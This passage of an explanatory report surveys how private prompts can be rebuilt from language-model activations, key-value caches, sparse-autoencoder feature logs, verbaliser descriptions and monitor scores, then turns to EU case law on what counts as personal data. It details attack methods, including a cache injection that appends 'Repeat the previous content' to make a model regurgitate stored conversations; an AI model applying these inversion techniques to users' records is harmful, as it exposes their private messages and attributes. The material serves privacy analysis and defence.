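The same approach works on much longer texts. From the middle layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Dong and colleagues rebuilt a 4,112-token medical prompt with a token F1 of 86.88. With the best settings, the average F1 for the 25 longest prompts was 96.7 in that medical collection and 97.9 in a mental-health collection. None of the long reconstructions was perfect, but the errors rarely hid the meaning. One 384-token reconstruction keeps nearly all of the writer's account of her pregnancy and her disputes with a former boyfriend, with a few garbled phrases such as "ex-boy boyfriend".

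Results vary between models. On Qwen2.5-Coder, a model for writing code, the attack exactly recovered 64% of the 50 longest prompts in a programming collection. It also worked on Llama-3.3-70B, with a token F1 of 88 on mental-health prompts. However, it took 7 times as long and used 10 times as much memory as on an 8B model.

An auditor without the weights can still try to rebuild prompts if they can send their own texts to the model and collect the resulting activations. They use the texts and activations to train T5, another language model, to turn activations back into text. This method recovered 61.4% of prompts exactly from Llama-3.1 when the prompts averaged 26 tokens and came from the same collection as the training texts. For prompts of about 1,000 tokens, the token F1 was 81.6, which Dong and colleagues consider comparable to the attack that uses the weights.

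This attack's success depends heavily on the training texts. After training on general requests, T5 reconstructed mental-health prompts well but produced nothing meaningful for programming prompts. The attack's mistakes are also harder to notice, because the output reads smoothly even when whole sentences are missing.

If the hidden model is a modified version of an open one, the auditor could instead train a copy of the open model to imitate the hidden one, then attack the copy. This worked less well, reaching a token F1 of 43 at best.

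Even a very simple attack can recover part of the text from early layers. In *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, a small network trained on about 900 examples identified roughly 59% of tokens from activations after the second layer, although the figure varied by about 10 points between runs. *LLM-Attack Suite* (2026) combines a trained network with SipIt's method. The network lists likely tokens for each activation, and the attack then recomputes the activations for sequences of those tokens and keeps the sequences that match, which again requires the model's weights.

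### Key-value caches

A key-value cache also has separate entries for each token, which makes it vulnerable to similar attacks. *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) considers a cloud company that runs a model inside protected hardware but, to save time, stores the caches unencrypted outside it. The paper tests three attacks on 1,000 real chatbot conversations.

A layer computes each key and value by multiplying the token's vector by a learned matrix. The inversion attack tries to reverse this multiplication, which requires the model's weights. In the first layer, this gives the token's input vector, which identifies the token. The attack recovered almost everything from the first layer of LLaMA-7B, but only noise from the middle and last layers, where the vectors already mix information from several tokens. It also failed on Llama-3.1-8B, whose shared heads reduce each 4,096-number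 vector to a key and a value of 1,024 numbers each, too few to solve for the original vector.

Like SipIt, the collision attack tries candidate tokens one position at a time and compares each resulting cache entry with the stored one, so it doesn't need to reverse any computation. It starts with the tokens to which the model assigns the highest probability, and accepts a candidate whose entry is unusually close. Any single layer of the cache is enough. Luo and colleagues used known prompts to set the acceptance threshold, and their reconstructions from Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.4 out of 100 on ROUGE-L whether they used the first, middle or last layer. The collision attack therefore works even when shared heads prevent the algebraic attack.

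An attacker whose weights differ slightly from the target model's gets mixed results. Luo and colleagues used the weights of Llama-3.1-8B to attack a version that another developer had trained further. The scores were 87 in the first layer, 12 in the middle layer and 48 in the last. When they used LLaMA-7B to attack Llama-2-7B, which was trained separately, the scores were about 5 or lower.

The injection attack loads the stolen cache into the model and adds the instruction "Repeat the previous content". The model then processes the cached conversation as its own context and often repeats part of it. The attack requires the cache from all layers but doesn't require a search. The average score was 42, which was enough to reveal the subject of many conversations.

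All of these models were open and had at most 8 billion parameters. The collision attack should also work for the operator of a larger closed model, because the operator has the weights. OpenAI says its cache doesn't hold the tokens themselves, but that would give little protection against someone who had both the cache and the model.

### When only one activation remains

An operator could keep only the activation at the last token. The theorem implies that this activation almost certainly differs from the one for any other prompt, but not that anyone can recover the prompt from it. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) makes this distinction and counts a model as invertible only if someone can find the reverse function in practice. For comparison, no one has found two files with the same SHA-256 hash, a cryptographic fingerprint that software uses to identify files,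 yet there is no efficient way to recover an unknown file from its hash.

As with embeddings, someone who suspected what a prompt contained could still test the guess. But they would need the exact text of the whole conversation, including any instructions from the operator, because the last activation depends on all of it.

SipIt can't be used directly on a single activation, because it needs earlier activations to check the first tokens. Nikolaou and colleagues left efficient exact recovery from a single final vector to future work.

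The closest test is in *GPT, But Backwards* by Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025). Their attack, SODA, tries to rebuild the prompt using the model's weights and next-token scores. The scores are computed directly from the final activation, so they contain much the same information. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches a proof that the probabilities computed from such scores also differ for every prompt.

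SODA adjusts a whole candidate prompt at once until its scores match those of the original prompt. The table shows how often it exactly recovered random token sequences when given their length.

| Model | 1 token (%) | 3 tokens (%) | 5 tokens (%) | 7 tokens (%) | 10 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 86.7 | 13.6 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 100.0 | 99.7 | 92.2 | 32.9 | 0.3 |
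| Qwen-2.5-3B | 100.0 | 93.8 | 42.4 | 2.9 | 0.0 |

Ordinary language is easier to recover than random tokens. On TinyStories-33M, a tiny model trained on children's stories, SODA recovered 87.6% of Reddit comments of up to 10 tokens, compared with 79.5% of random sequences. With several restarts, it recovered some natural texts of up to 17 tokens. The 12-token lithium question might therefore be recoverable from a very small model, but the results for Qwen-2.5-3B suggest that SODA would perform poorly on a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B.

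Skapars and colleagues also tested SODA on 5,000 invented messages of 15 to 24 tokens that contained private details. It recovered no message exactly. It correctly placed 139 private tokens, including 9 from passwords and 15 from identity-card numbers, but these were less than 1% of the private tokens in the messages.

An attacker who only wants a prompt's meaning can train a model to guess it from activations, as with embeddings. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) trained T5 on 2.68 million prompts, each paired with a single activation from Llama 3.2 1B. The aim was to recover what a prompt was about even if its wording was unlike anything in the training data.

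## What do feature logs and monitor scores reveal about a person?

A feature log can reveal that someone takes psychiatric medicine even if nobody can recover the message in which they mentioned it. A stored record can disclose something about a person in three ways. Someone might rebuild the text, infer an attribute of the writer, such as an illness or a native language, or link two records from the same person.

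The feature log for the lithium question lists about 50 active features for each of 12 tokens. To rebuild the text, someone would have to work out the original sentence from those 600 entries. Inferring an attribute is much easier. If an entry described as "psychiatric medication" appears close to entries for alcohol and for people writing about themselves, that suggests the writer takes such a medicine. To link records, someone would have to recognize that this log and another, perhaps from a different service, belong to the same person, although neither includes a name.

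### How much a feature log can hold

If an SAE has 65,536 features and 50 are active at each token, the choice of features can carry up to 586 bits of information per token. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The figure comes from counting the possible sets of 50:

log₂ (65,536 choose 50) ≈ 586

Identifying one of 65,536 (2¹⁶) features takes 16 bits, so listing 50 of them takes 800 bits. Their order doesn't matter, which saves log₂(50!), or about 214 bits.

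By comparison, identifying one token in Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary of roughly 128,000 takes about 17 bits, and identifying all 12 tokens of the lithium question takes about 204. The features active at the question mark alone would have enough capacity to encode the whole message. Storing each feature's strength in 2 bytes would add as many as 800 bits per token. *PrivacyScalpel* (Frikha, Ar Razi and colleagues, 2025) used a feature dictionary the same size as the one above but with 512 active features, which raises the limit for the choice of features to about 4,300 bits.

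These figures are the most information a log could hold, and they don't prove that anyone can recover the text. *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (Hoefler, Mueller and Samek, 2026) uses the same formula and treats the result as an upper bound. Real logs must contain much less, because features tend to occur together. A feature for medicines will often be active alongside one for doses, and most of the possible sets of 50 will never occur.

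### Rebuilding the text from features

No published study appears to have tried to rebuild text from SAE feature logs. An attacker could try two methods, and the evidence on both is indirect.

The first method uses the SAE's decoder to turn the logged features back into an approximate activation. The attacker could then run an inversion attack on that copy. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurate such copies are at the tokens that make up names, patient numbers, phone numbers and email addresses. The table gives the distance between the copy and the original as a percentage of the original vector's length.

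| Model | Layer | Error at all tokens (%) | Error at personal details (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 of 32 | 5.2 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 16 of 32 | 6.8 | 13.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24 of 32 | 10.5 | 39.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9 of 36 | 5.9 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18 of 36 | 8.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27 of 36 | 11.3 | 35.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9 of 42 | 5.1 | 2.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 20 of 42 | 10.3 | 6.4 |
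| Gemma-2-9B | 31 of 42 | 9.7 | 8.8 |

The decoder restores personal details almost completely in early layers, but in the deepest layer tested, two of the three models lose more than a third of them. The test was also easy for these SAEs, because Lee and colleagues trained them on invented clinical notes much like the test notes. The best general-purpose SAE in Koriagin and colleagues' study left about 28% of the variation unexplained.

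The reconstruction error contains whatever the dictionary has no features for. A rare surname probably has no feature of its own, so the decoder would approximate it from features for names in general. Existing attacks may not work on activations reconstructed this way, because SipIt accepts a token only if it reproduces the stored activation almost exactly, and Słowikowski and Majewski also started from exact activations.

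In the second method, someone with both the model and the SAE could run candidate tokens through them and compare the resulting features with the log, one position at a time, much as SipIt does with activations. The decoder's error wouldn't matter, because both sets of features come from the same encoder. For the ninth token of the lithium question, the attacker would look for a token that activates the same 50 features at the same strengths.

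The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues doesn't guarantee a unique match here, because the encoder keeps only 50 strengths from a vector of 4,096 numbers, and many different vectors would produce the same entry. But two plausible words would be confused only if they agreed on all 50 features and strengths, which seems unlikely. An operator that logs features for every token should probably assume it could recover much of the text. Keeping only each feature's highest value across a document, as Dugan and colleagues did, would block the position-by-position search, although an attacker could still test guesses at the whole message.

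### Evidence from sparse activations in image models

In the closest experiment, Hoefler and colleagues studied an image-recognition network whose first layers run on a device, which sends only the largest 5% of the activations to a server. They asked whether an attacker learns more from the values of these activations or from their positions, meaning which units are active. In a feature log, the positions correspond to the feature numbers and the values to the strengths.

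The attacker trains a network to rebuild photographs from what the device sends. Hoefler and colleagues then used face-recognition software to match each rebuilt face to one of 211 people, always using a photograph of the person other than the one being rebuilt.

| What the attacker receives | Correct person identified (%) |
|---|---|
| All activations | 38.4 |
| Largest 5%, positions and values | 24.9 |
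| Positions only | 24.5 |
| Values only, at random positions | 1.1 |
| Random positions | 0.6 |

The positions alone were almost as revealing as the positions and values together. Using only the positions, an attacker who had trained on photographs of other people still identified 20.8% of people, compared with 0.47% for random guessing. If the same were true of text, an operator would gain very little privacy by deleting the strengths from a feature log and keeping the feature numbers.

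There is good reason to doubt that the result fully applies to SAE features. In an image network, each unit corresponds to a place in the picture, so the active units partly trace the outline of a face. When Hoefler and colleagues shuffled blocks of the pattern, identification fell to 1.1%. SAE features have no spatial layout, so an attacker would have to rely on their meanings.

The study's results also depended heavily on the choice of attack. An attack that only searched for a matching image, without training on examples, recovered almost nothing from the positions. It scored 0.076 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect copy, while the trained attack scored 0.751. One failed attack on a feature log would therefore be weak evidence that the log is safe.

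In *SparLeak*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) inferred attributes of users' queries with 90.9% success from traces of which earlier tokens a model's attention selected. This is the nearest result for text, though it concerns sparsity in attention rather than in features.

### Inferring attributes from a labelled log

If a log includes descriptions of its features, nobody needs to reconstruct the text to learn what it was about. *AuditBench* (2026), which tests methods of finding hidden behaviours in models, produces a log much like the one in the lithium example. The log records the 50 strongest features at each token from one layer of Llama 3.3 70B, with a written explanation of each. Another language model then removes features that only reflect syntax and tokens whose features don't form a coherent group. A company could use the same steps to turn millions of log entries into short lists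 of topics.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) gives examples with politically sensitive questions. One question, about how practitioners of Falun Gong (a spiritual movement banned in China) organise protests abroad, activated a feature for distributing leaflets. Another, about symbols used to remember June 4, 1989, the date of the Tiananmen Square crackdown, activated two features related to protests. The experimenters had generated the feature descriptions from text that excluded keywords about sensitive Chinese topics, so a log can point to a sensitive subject even if no description names it.

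A log can show the topic of a message without revealing a fact about the writer. A historian might ask about 1989, and a pharmacist might ask about lithium. The lithium log is more revealing because the message says "I am taking", and a feature for first-person statements could be active near the one for medication. This kind of combination is easier to find because the model mixes information between tokens.

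Features can also show where a message contains personal details. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a system that the Japanese company Rakuten deployed in 2025. Llama 3.1 8B reads users' messages, an SAE converts its activations into features, and a classifier labels each token as part of a name, address, phone number or email address, or as none of these. The system scored 96 out of 100 on F1, which drops with both missed details and false alarms. Llama 3.1 8B scored 51 when asked to find the details itself.

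Goodfire trained the classifier on invented messages and it worked on real ones, so an attacker might not need real examples either. But the classifier finds where a name is, which is easier than working out whose name it is. Its success is also not specific to SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods without SAEs could achieve similar results on a range of classification tasks.

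An operator might try to make a log safe by deleting the features for personal details. Frikha and colleagues tried something similar inside a model. They set the features that were most active on email addresses to zero while the model wrote. The share of addresses that the model leaked from its training data fell from 5.15% to as low as 0.0%.

Lee and colleagues give reasons for caution. They tested 36 combinations of model, layer and type of personal detail, changing one selected feature in each. In 17 cases, the model became clearly less likely to produce the detail, which is the usual sign of success. Only one case passed stricter tests, which required the change to have a much larger effect than a random one of the same size. In three of the nine layers they examined, the selection method chose the same feature for names, patient numbers, phone numbers and email addresses.

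Both studies measured what a model writes, not what someone can read in a log. Still, the results suggest that a feature can be linked with email addresses without containing all the information about them. Deleting that feature from a log could leave enough information in the other features to identify the person.

### Turning stored vectors into sentences

Activation verbalisers are language models that describe activations in words, so the reader needs no list of features. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer questions about stored vectors. The user writes a prompt with placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as "What medicine does the writer mention?" After the oracle's second layer, software adds a stored vector v to the activation h at each placeholder:

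h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as h. The oracle then processes the prompt as usual and writes an answer. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples. These included questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about texts, and predicting the words just before or after the stored activations. For Qwen3-8B, training took 10 hours on one H100 graphics processor.

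Karvonen and colleagues designed the oracle's input to accept SAE feature vectors as well as activations. Someone could therefore question an oracle about the features in a log, or about the activation that the SAE's decoder rebuilds from them. It is unclear how well this would work. Karvonen and colleagues tried extra training on interpreting SAE features, but it gave mixed results and they left it out of the final method.

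A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together at Anthropic. The verbaliser writes a description z of an activation h, and the reconstructor R tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training minimises the average of:

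‖h − R(z)‖²

A good description has to preserve what distinguishes one activation from another. Both models first train on summaries written by Claude, which keeps the descriptions readable. The trained systems recovered 60–80% of the variation in the activations from descriptions of fewer than 500 tokens.

These descriptions can include a user's gender or occupation when the conversation gives clues to them. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 once answered an English message in Russian. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply began, and suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker because of misleading cues. A stored activation can therefore contain a guess about origins the user never stated, and the guess may be wrong.

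In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B for a blogger's age group, or for the native language of someone who had written an essay in English. For almost every wording of the question, the model answered more accurately from a natural language autoencoder's descriptions of four to eight randomly chosen activations than from the text. A small sample of activations can thus reveal attributes that the model fails to report when it reads the whole text. However, Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model, did much better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, so the activations may reveal little that a strong model couldn't infer from the text.

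Verbalisers also produce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an NLA's claims about the general theme of a text were more accurate than its claims about details. Given a passage on Korean historical records, the NLA named a source that the passage didn't mention. For the lithium question, a description might correctly mention alcohol and psychiatric medicine but name the wrong drug. Claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so someone with the full set of activations can filter out some errors.

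### Do verbalisers just repeat the input?

Critics object that verbalisers may guess the text around an activation and paraphrase it, without reading anything else in the model. The training gives this objection some support. Activation Oracles' training includes predicting the preceding words, and Bazzani and Mossing point out that an NLA could satisfy its objective by copying the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues observed that their NLA sometimes quoted whole sentences from the input.

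Two experiments show that repetition is not the full explanation. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used models trained with other researchers' methods to hide a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"). They gave the models identical prompts containing none of these words. A model's own secret word appeared in the descriptions at 12% to 25% of the tokens, and another model's word at no more than 2.8%. Since the text was the same, the difference must have come from the activations.

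In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) added and subtracted activations, as in "king − man + woman", so each resulting vector did not come from any single text. At the best position, descriptions of these vectors named the expected answer, such as "queen", 80% to 87% of the time and hardly ever mentioned the subtracted word.

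When a verbaliser repeats the lithium question, it reconstructs part of the person's message. Researchers who want to know what the model is computing consider this repetition a flaw, but it also discloses what the person wrote. If the verbaliser's output goes beyond the question, it has inferred an attribute of the person.

The computation required is unlikely to deter anyone who wants to read a few records. Trained NLAs are publicly available for four open models, and each description takes about 130 tokens to write. Long transcripts require more computation, but Torrielli and colleagues found that on three of four datasets, describing a well-chosen 5% of tokens gave 95.8% of the success rate of describing them all. They were looking for attacks and concealment, so finding personal details might require a different selection of tokens.

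### Linking two records

Records are easiest to link when they come from the same message. Suppose a company stores its customers' chats under their names and gives researchers a feature log of the same chats with the names removed. Anyone with the chats, the model and the SAE can run each chat through the model and SAE again and look for the matching log. The features should agree almost exactly if the earlier context and instructions are the same. A match links the log to a named customer, even if the log alone would not reveal the name.

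A description can also serve as the link. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions from a system built by the researcher Chalnev picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. The paper argues that a description can do this without describing the activation well. Identification alone may be enough to matter for privacy, because a vague or partly false description could still lead back to one record.

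Linking different messages from the same person is harder, and none of these studies tested it on feature logs. The face experiment comes closest because it matched people across different photographs. For text, an attacker would need traits that persist from one message to the next, such as a native language, an unusual job or a long-term illness. About 33 bits are enough to give every living person a different number, and a feature log can hold far more. It is still unknown whether its features are stable and distinctive enough to single out a writer.

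### What a probe score reveals

Almost no text can be recovered from a probe score. A 2-byte score has at most 65,536 possible values, or 16 bits, which is slightly too few to identify one token in Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary. Many messages get nearly the same score, so a cyberattack probe's score of 0.03 could come from a question about lithium, football or tax. For the same reason, a single score is a poor way to link unlabelled records.

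A monitor score reveals the attribute that the probe's developers chose to detect, such as a mention of mental illness. An operator that stores a hundred scores for each message has something close to a feature log, with the descriptions chosen in advance.

Suppose a misuse probe gives a message a score of 0.97, and the operator stores that score with the account number and the time. The entry is in effect a statement that the account holder probably asked for help with a cyberattack. The chance that this is true depends on how rare such requests are. If, for illustration, 100 messages in a million are real requests, and the probe catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, it will also flag about 1,000 harmless messages. Only about 8% of the flagged messages would then be real requests. The other 92% of entries would still be statements about their account holders, and anyone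 who relied on them could restrict or report an innocent person.

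## How does EU law decide whether information is personal data?

Information is personal data if it relates to a living person and there is a realistic way to identify them. These two conditions come from Article 4(1) of the GDPR and from Recital 26, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles. The information doesn't have to be true, so a record that wrongly links an account holder with a cyberattack can still be personal data.

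Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, deciding whether someone is identifiable requires considering all the means reasonably likely to be used to identify them, "either by the controller or by another person", taking into account cost, time and available technology. If the person is not identifiable, the information is anonymous and the GDPR doesn't apply.

The two conditions are separate. A patient's record still relates to the patient after a hospital removes the name, but it is personal data only if someone can work out whose record it is. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which has the final say on what EU law means, has clarified both conditions in a series of cases.

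### Content, purpose and effect

The leading case on "relating to" is *Nowak* (2017). Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an exam and asked for a copy of his script. The Irish data-protection authority said exam scripts were not generally personal data. The Court disagreed and held that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them.

Nowak's answers were linked to him in all three ways. Their content showed what he knew and how he reasoned, their purpose was to assess his ability, and the result could affect his chances of entering the profession. The comments on his answers also related to him, even though the examiner wrote them.

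One link is enough for information to relate to a person. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data-protection authorities, gives examples in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft published for consultation. A house's value is mainly information about the house, but it relates to the owner by its purpose when an authority uses it to set the owner's tax. A taxi company might collect its cars' locations only to plan better routes, but the same data shows when a driver takes a break. The data relates to the driver by its effect, because there is a concrete possibility that the company will treat the driver differently.

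The lithium question relates to its writer by its content, because the writer mentions taking the medicine. If a company used the question to estimate the writer's health risks, it would also relate to the writer by its purpose.

According to the EDPB, information can relate to a person even if it takes further processing to reveal the connection. Records that look like lists of decimals, such as embeddings, could therefore relate to a person.

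### Whose knowledge counts

Identifying someone means distinguishing them from other people in a given context, so that they can be treated differently. This doesn't require a name. The EDPB describes a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person does both. That combination identifies the person on that street. Similarly, an advertising company that knows a website visitor only by a code derived from their device's settings still identifies them, because it can recognise them on other sites and choose which adverts they see.

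It is harder to decide whose knowledge counts. Recital 26 mentions "another person", which could mean anyone in the world. On that reading, a file with codes in place of names would be personal data for everyone who held it, as long as someone had the list that matches codes to names. On a narrower reading, only the holder's own realistic means of identifying people would matter. Over five cases, the Court has settled on a position between the two.

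*Breyer* (2016) concerned the IP addresses of people who visited German government websites. Many home connections receive a new address from time to time, and only the internet provider knows which customer had which address. The Court held that the addresses were personal data for the government if it had a legal way to identify the customer with the provider's help. German law appeared to allow this, since a website operator could contact the authorities after a cyberattack, and they could get the customer's identity from the provider.

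Information that identifies someone can therefore count even if another party holds it, but the Court held that a means of identification is not reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits it, or if it would take so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant in practice. *Breyer* and *Nowak* both arose under the law that preceded the GDPR, which had nearly the same definition of personal data.

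In *Scania* (2023), the Court considered when data is personal for an organisation that passes it on. EU law requires vehicle manufacturers to give independent repairers certain information, including vehicle identification numbers. On its own, a number identifies a vehicle, but the registration certificate shows it with the owner's name. The Court held that the number is personal data for a repairer who can reasonably match it to a person. In that case, it is also indirectly personal data for the manufacturer that supplies it, even if the manufacturer couldn't make the match.

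In *IAB Europe* (2024), an association of online advertising companies ran a standard for recording each web user's consent choices as a string of characters. The string didn't name anyone, and the association couldn't match it to a user without outside help. However, the association's own rules required its members to give it identifying information on request, and the Court held that this was enough to make the string personal data for the association. In *Breyer*, the missing information had to be obtained through public authorities instead.

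On the same day, the Court decided *OC v Commission*. The EU's anti-fraud office had published a press release about a researcher suspected of misusing a grant. It left out her name but gave details such as her gender, nationality and the size of the grant. The release was meant for journalists, and the Court considered that investigative journalists are better at research than an average reader. Information that is anonymous to most readers can thus be personal data if the people likely to receive it have the skills to identify the person.

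### EDPS v SRB

The most important recent judgment is *EDPS v SRB*, from September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB) is the EU agency that deals with failing banks. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular collapsed, the SRB invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It sent some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte with codes in place of the commenters' names. Only the SRB could match the codes to people.

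Several authors complained that the SRB had never told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, agreed. The SRB then won in the EU's General Court, and the EDPS appealed.

The CJEU's press release on the judgment, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025), sets out three findings. The first is that personal opinions relate to their authors because they express a person's thinking, so the EDPS didn't need to analyse the content, purpose and effect of each comment. This finding may be relevant to chat messages, many of which contain opinions.

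The second finding is that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone. If the codes and other safeguards effectively prevent a recipient from identifying who wrote the comments, the comments may be anonymous for that recipient while remaining personal data for the SRB.

Third, the Court held that the SRB's duty to tell people about recipients depended on the SRB's own position when it collected the comments. The SRB knew then who had written them, so it had to tell those people about Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone. The Court therefore didn't have to decide whether the comments were personal data for Deloitte. It set aside the General Court's judgment and sent the case back.

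The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

### One file, different holders

The same file can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. Lawyers call this the relative approach, and Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*, reads *EDPS v SRB* as confirming it. An organisation that keeps the original names can't call its coded copy anonymous just because a recipient couldn't match the codes to the names.

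The relative approach doesn't mean that every recipient can rely on its own ignorance. The table gives three examples from the EDPB's draft guidelines.

| Transfer | Whose ability to identify people counts | Is the file personal data for the recipient? |
|---|---|---|
| A shop sends customer records to an agency that analyses them for the shop | The shop's | Yes |
| A hospital sends patient records without identifying details to an institute for its own research | The institute's | Only if the institute could identify patients |
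| Websites send an advertising company the pages each visitor viewed, with a code for the visitor | The advertising company's | Yes, because it can tell visitors apart and target them |

The agency in the first row is a processor, so whether its data is personal is judged from the shop's perspective, even if the agency couldn't identify any customers itself. Otherwise, a controller could escape much of the GDPR by handing its data to a contractor without the names. The institute decides why and how to use the records, so its own ability to identify people matters.

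A second limit applies when the holder is likely to share the data. Suppose a company holds coded survey answers and cannot identify who wrote them. The answers may be anonymous for the company as long as it keeps them to itself. According to the EDPB, this changes if the company is reasonably likely to pass the answers to someone else and "it cannot be ruled out" that the recipient has realistic means of identifying the respondents. The answers are then personal data for the recipient, for the transfer itself and, indirectly, for the company.

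The EDPB bases this rule on *Scania* and *EDPS v SRB*. Under the rule, the transfer must be reasonably likely, but it is enough that the recipient might have the means to identify someone. A company that shares data widely, or knows little about its recipients, would therefore find it hard to claim that the data is anonymous.

### What counts as a realistic means

The EDPB adopted the draft guidelines on 7 July 2026 for public consultation, so the wording may change. The final version will replace advice from 2014. EDPB guidelines don't bind the Court, but they show how national authorities are likely to apply the law.

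For data to be anonymous, the probability of identification has to be insignificant in practice, though it doesn't have to be zero. The EDPB lists factors that affect this probability, including how unique and precise the records are, who has access, what other information is available, and which technological developments are foreseeable. Depending on the case, the assessment may have to cover identification by dishonest employees, intelligence agencies and criminals as well as by the intended recipients.

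In *Breyer*, the Court excluded illegal means of identifying someone, so including criminals might seem to conflict with that judgment. The EDPB accepts that people can generally be assumed to obey the law, but it would set that assumption aside if there were evidence of a concrete risk, such as weak enforcement, poor security or earlier breaches in similar situations. The Court has not yet ruled on how far this exception goes.

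The EDPB cautions against relying on a company's "lack of motivation" to identify people, because motives are hard to prove and can change, identification can happen by accident, and outside circumstances can force a company to identify someone. The EDPB does allow the assessment to consider motivation more objectively, by comparing what a re-identified record would be worth to someone with the cost and risk of re-identifying it.

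The EDPB doesn't expect cost to be much of an obstacle for most known identification techniques. Many run on ordinary hardware in a reasonable time, and the EDPB expects AI agents to make them cheaper still. The main expense is often finding the extra information that connects a record to a person. AI may reduce that expense too, at least when the information is public but scattered across many sources. An assessment based on the hours a human researcher would need could therefore soon be out of date.

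### Three criteria for anonymity

The guidelines offer two ways to test whether a dataset is anonymous. One, the contextual approach, examines whether each relevant person or organisation could realistically identify anyone in the data. It follows the legal standard closely, but the assessor may overlook someone who holds useful information and wrongly conclude that the data is anonymous.

Under the simplified approach, a company checks whether identification is possible at all, regardless of who holds the data. This makes the company more likely to treat legally anonymous data as personal. A company can choose this approach for convenience, but a critic can't use the result to prove that the company broke the law. The EDPB suggests combining the two approaches by first looking for any possible attack, then checking whether a relevant party could carry it out.

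Both approaches use the same three criteria. Data that meets all of them can be treated as anonymous.

**No Record Isolation** means that no combination of values in the data is unique to one person. A record includes everything in the dataset that its holder knows to be about the same person, even if it is spread over several rows. Longer records are more likely to be unique. For example, 20 yes-or-no attributes have 2²⁰ possible combinations, or about a million, so if 1,000 people had random and independent values, nearly all of them would have a unique record.

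**No Linkage** means that nobody can match a record to information about the same person elsewhere. In the EDPB's example, a research institute has a table of diagnoses with each patient's sex, year of birth and shortened postcode. A friend who knew these details about a patient, and knew that the patient was in the table, could look for the matching diagnosis. Under the simplified approach, this possibility is enough for the table to fail the criterion.

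The contextual approach can lead to a different result. The institute has deleted the original data and has strong security, but it assumes that the table might still leak. It considers who could end up with a copy, such as its own staff, hackers and public authorities. None of them would know that a particular patient was included, and the institute considers it extremely unlikely that the leaked table would reach a patient's friends or family. The EDPB stresses that this conclusion depends on the facts.

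**No Inference** means that nobody can use the data to learn something specific and meaningful about an individual. Totals can fail this test. In one example, a company publishes that its engineers earn €550,000 a year in total. An internal report shows that there are six engineers and that a team of five of them earns €480,000. Anyone with both documents can calculate that the sixth earns €70,000.

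An inference is not meaningful in this sense if it comes only from general knowledge or patterns in the wider population. A bank might learn from old loan records that people with certain attributes often fail to repay, and use this to predict whether a new customer will repay. The prediction is personal data about the new customer, but it doesn't make the old records personal data about that customer.

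The EDPB gives a formal way to tell the difference. Let D be the original dataset, and let A(D) be the supposedly anonymous version. Let D′ be the same dataset without anything about John Smith, and S some fact about him. Then compare two attempts to infer S:

- from A(D), which someone produced with his data
- from A(D′), which someone produced without it

If both attempts work equally well, the inference comes from data about other people. If only the first works, A(D) contains information about John Smith. The comparison requires the original dataset, so the guidelines allow other arguments when the holder has deleted it.

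An attack can violate the criterion even if it succeeds against only one person in a large dataset, as long as the result is accurate and certain enough to distinguish that person. But the attacker has to know which result to trust. For example, a method that correctly infers one employee's salary and gets all the others wrong doesn't violate the criterion if the attacker can't tell which salary is right.

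Data that fails a criterion isn't automatically personal. The holder then has to check whether the isolated or linked records would let someone single out an individual. If even some of the people in a dataset can still be identified, the holder has to treat the whole dataset as containing personal data unless it handles the parts separately.

The EDPB warns that attacks are most likely to work on separate records that hold many detailed values about each person. Averages and other statistics are usually safer. The warning is relevant to vectors with thousands of entries, but the guidelines don't mention embeddings or activations in their legal analysis or their list of factors for judging attacks. They briefly discuss AI models and refer to the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 on that subject.

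### The dispute over the definition

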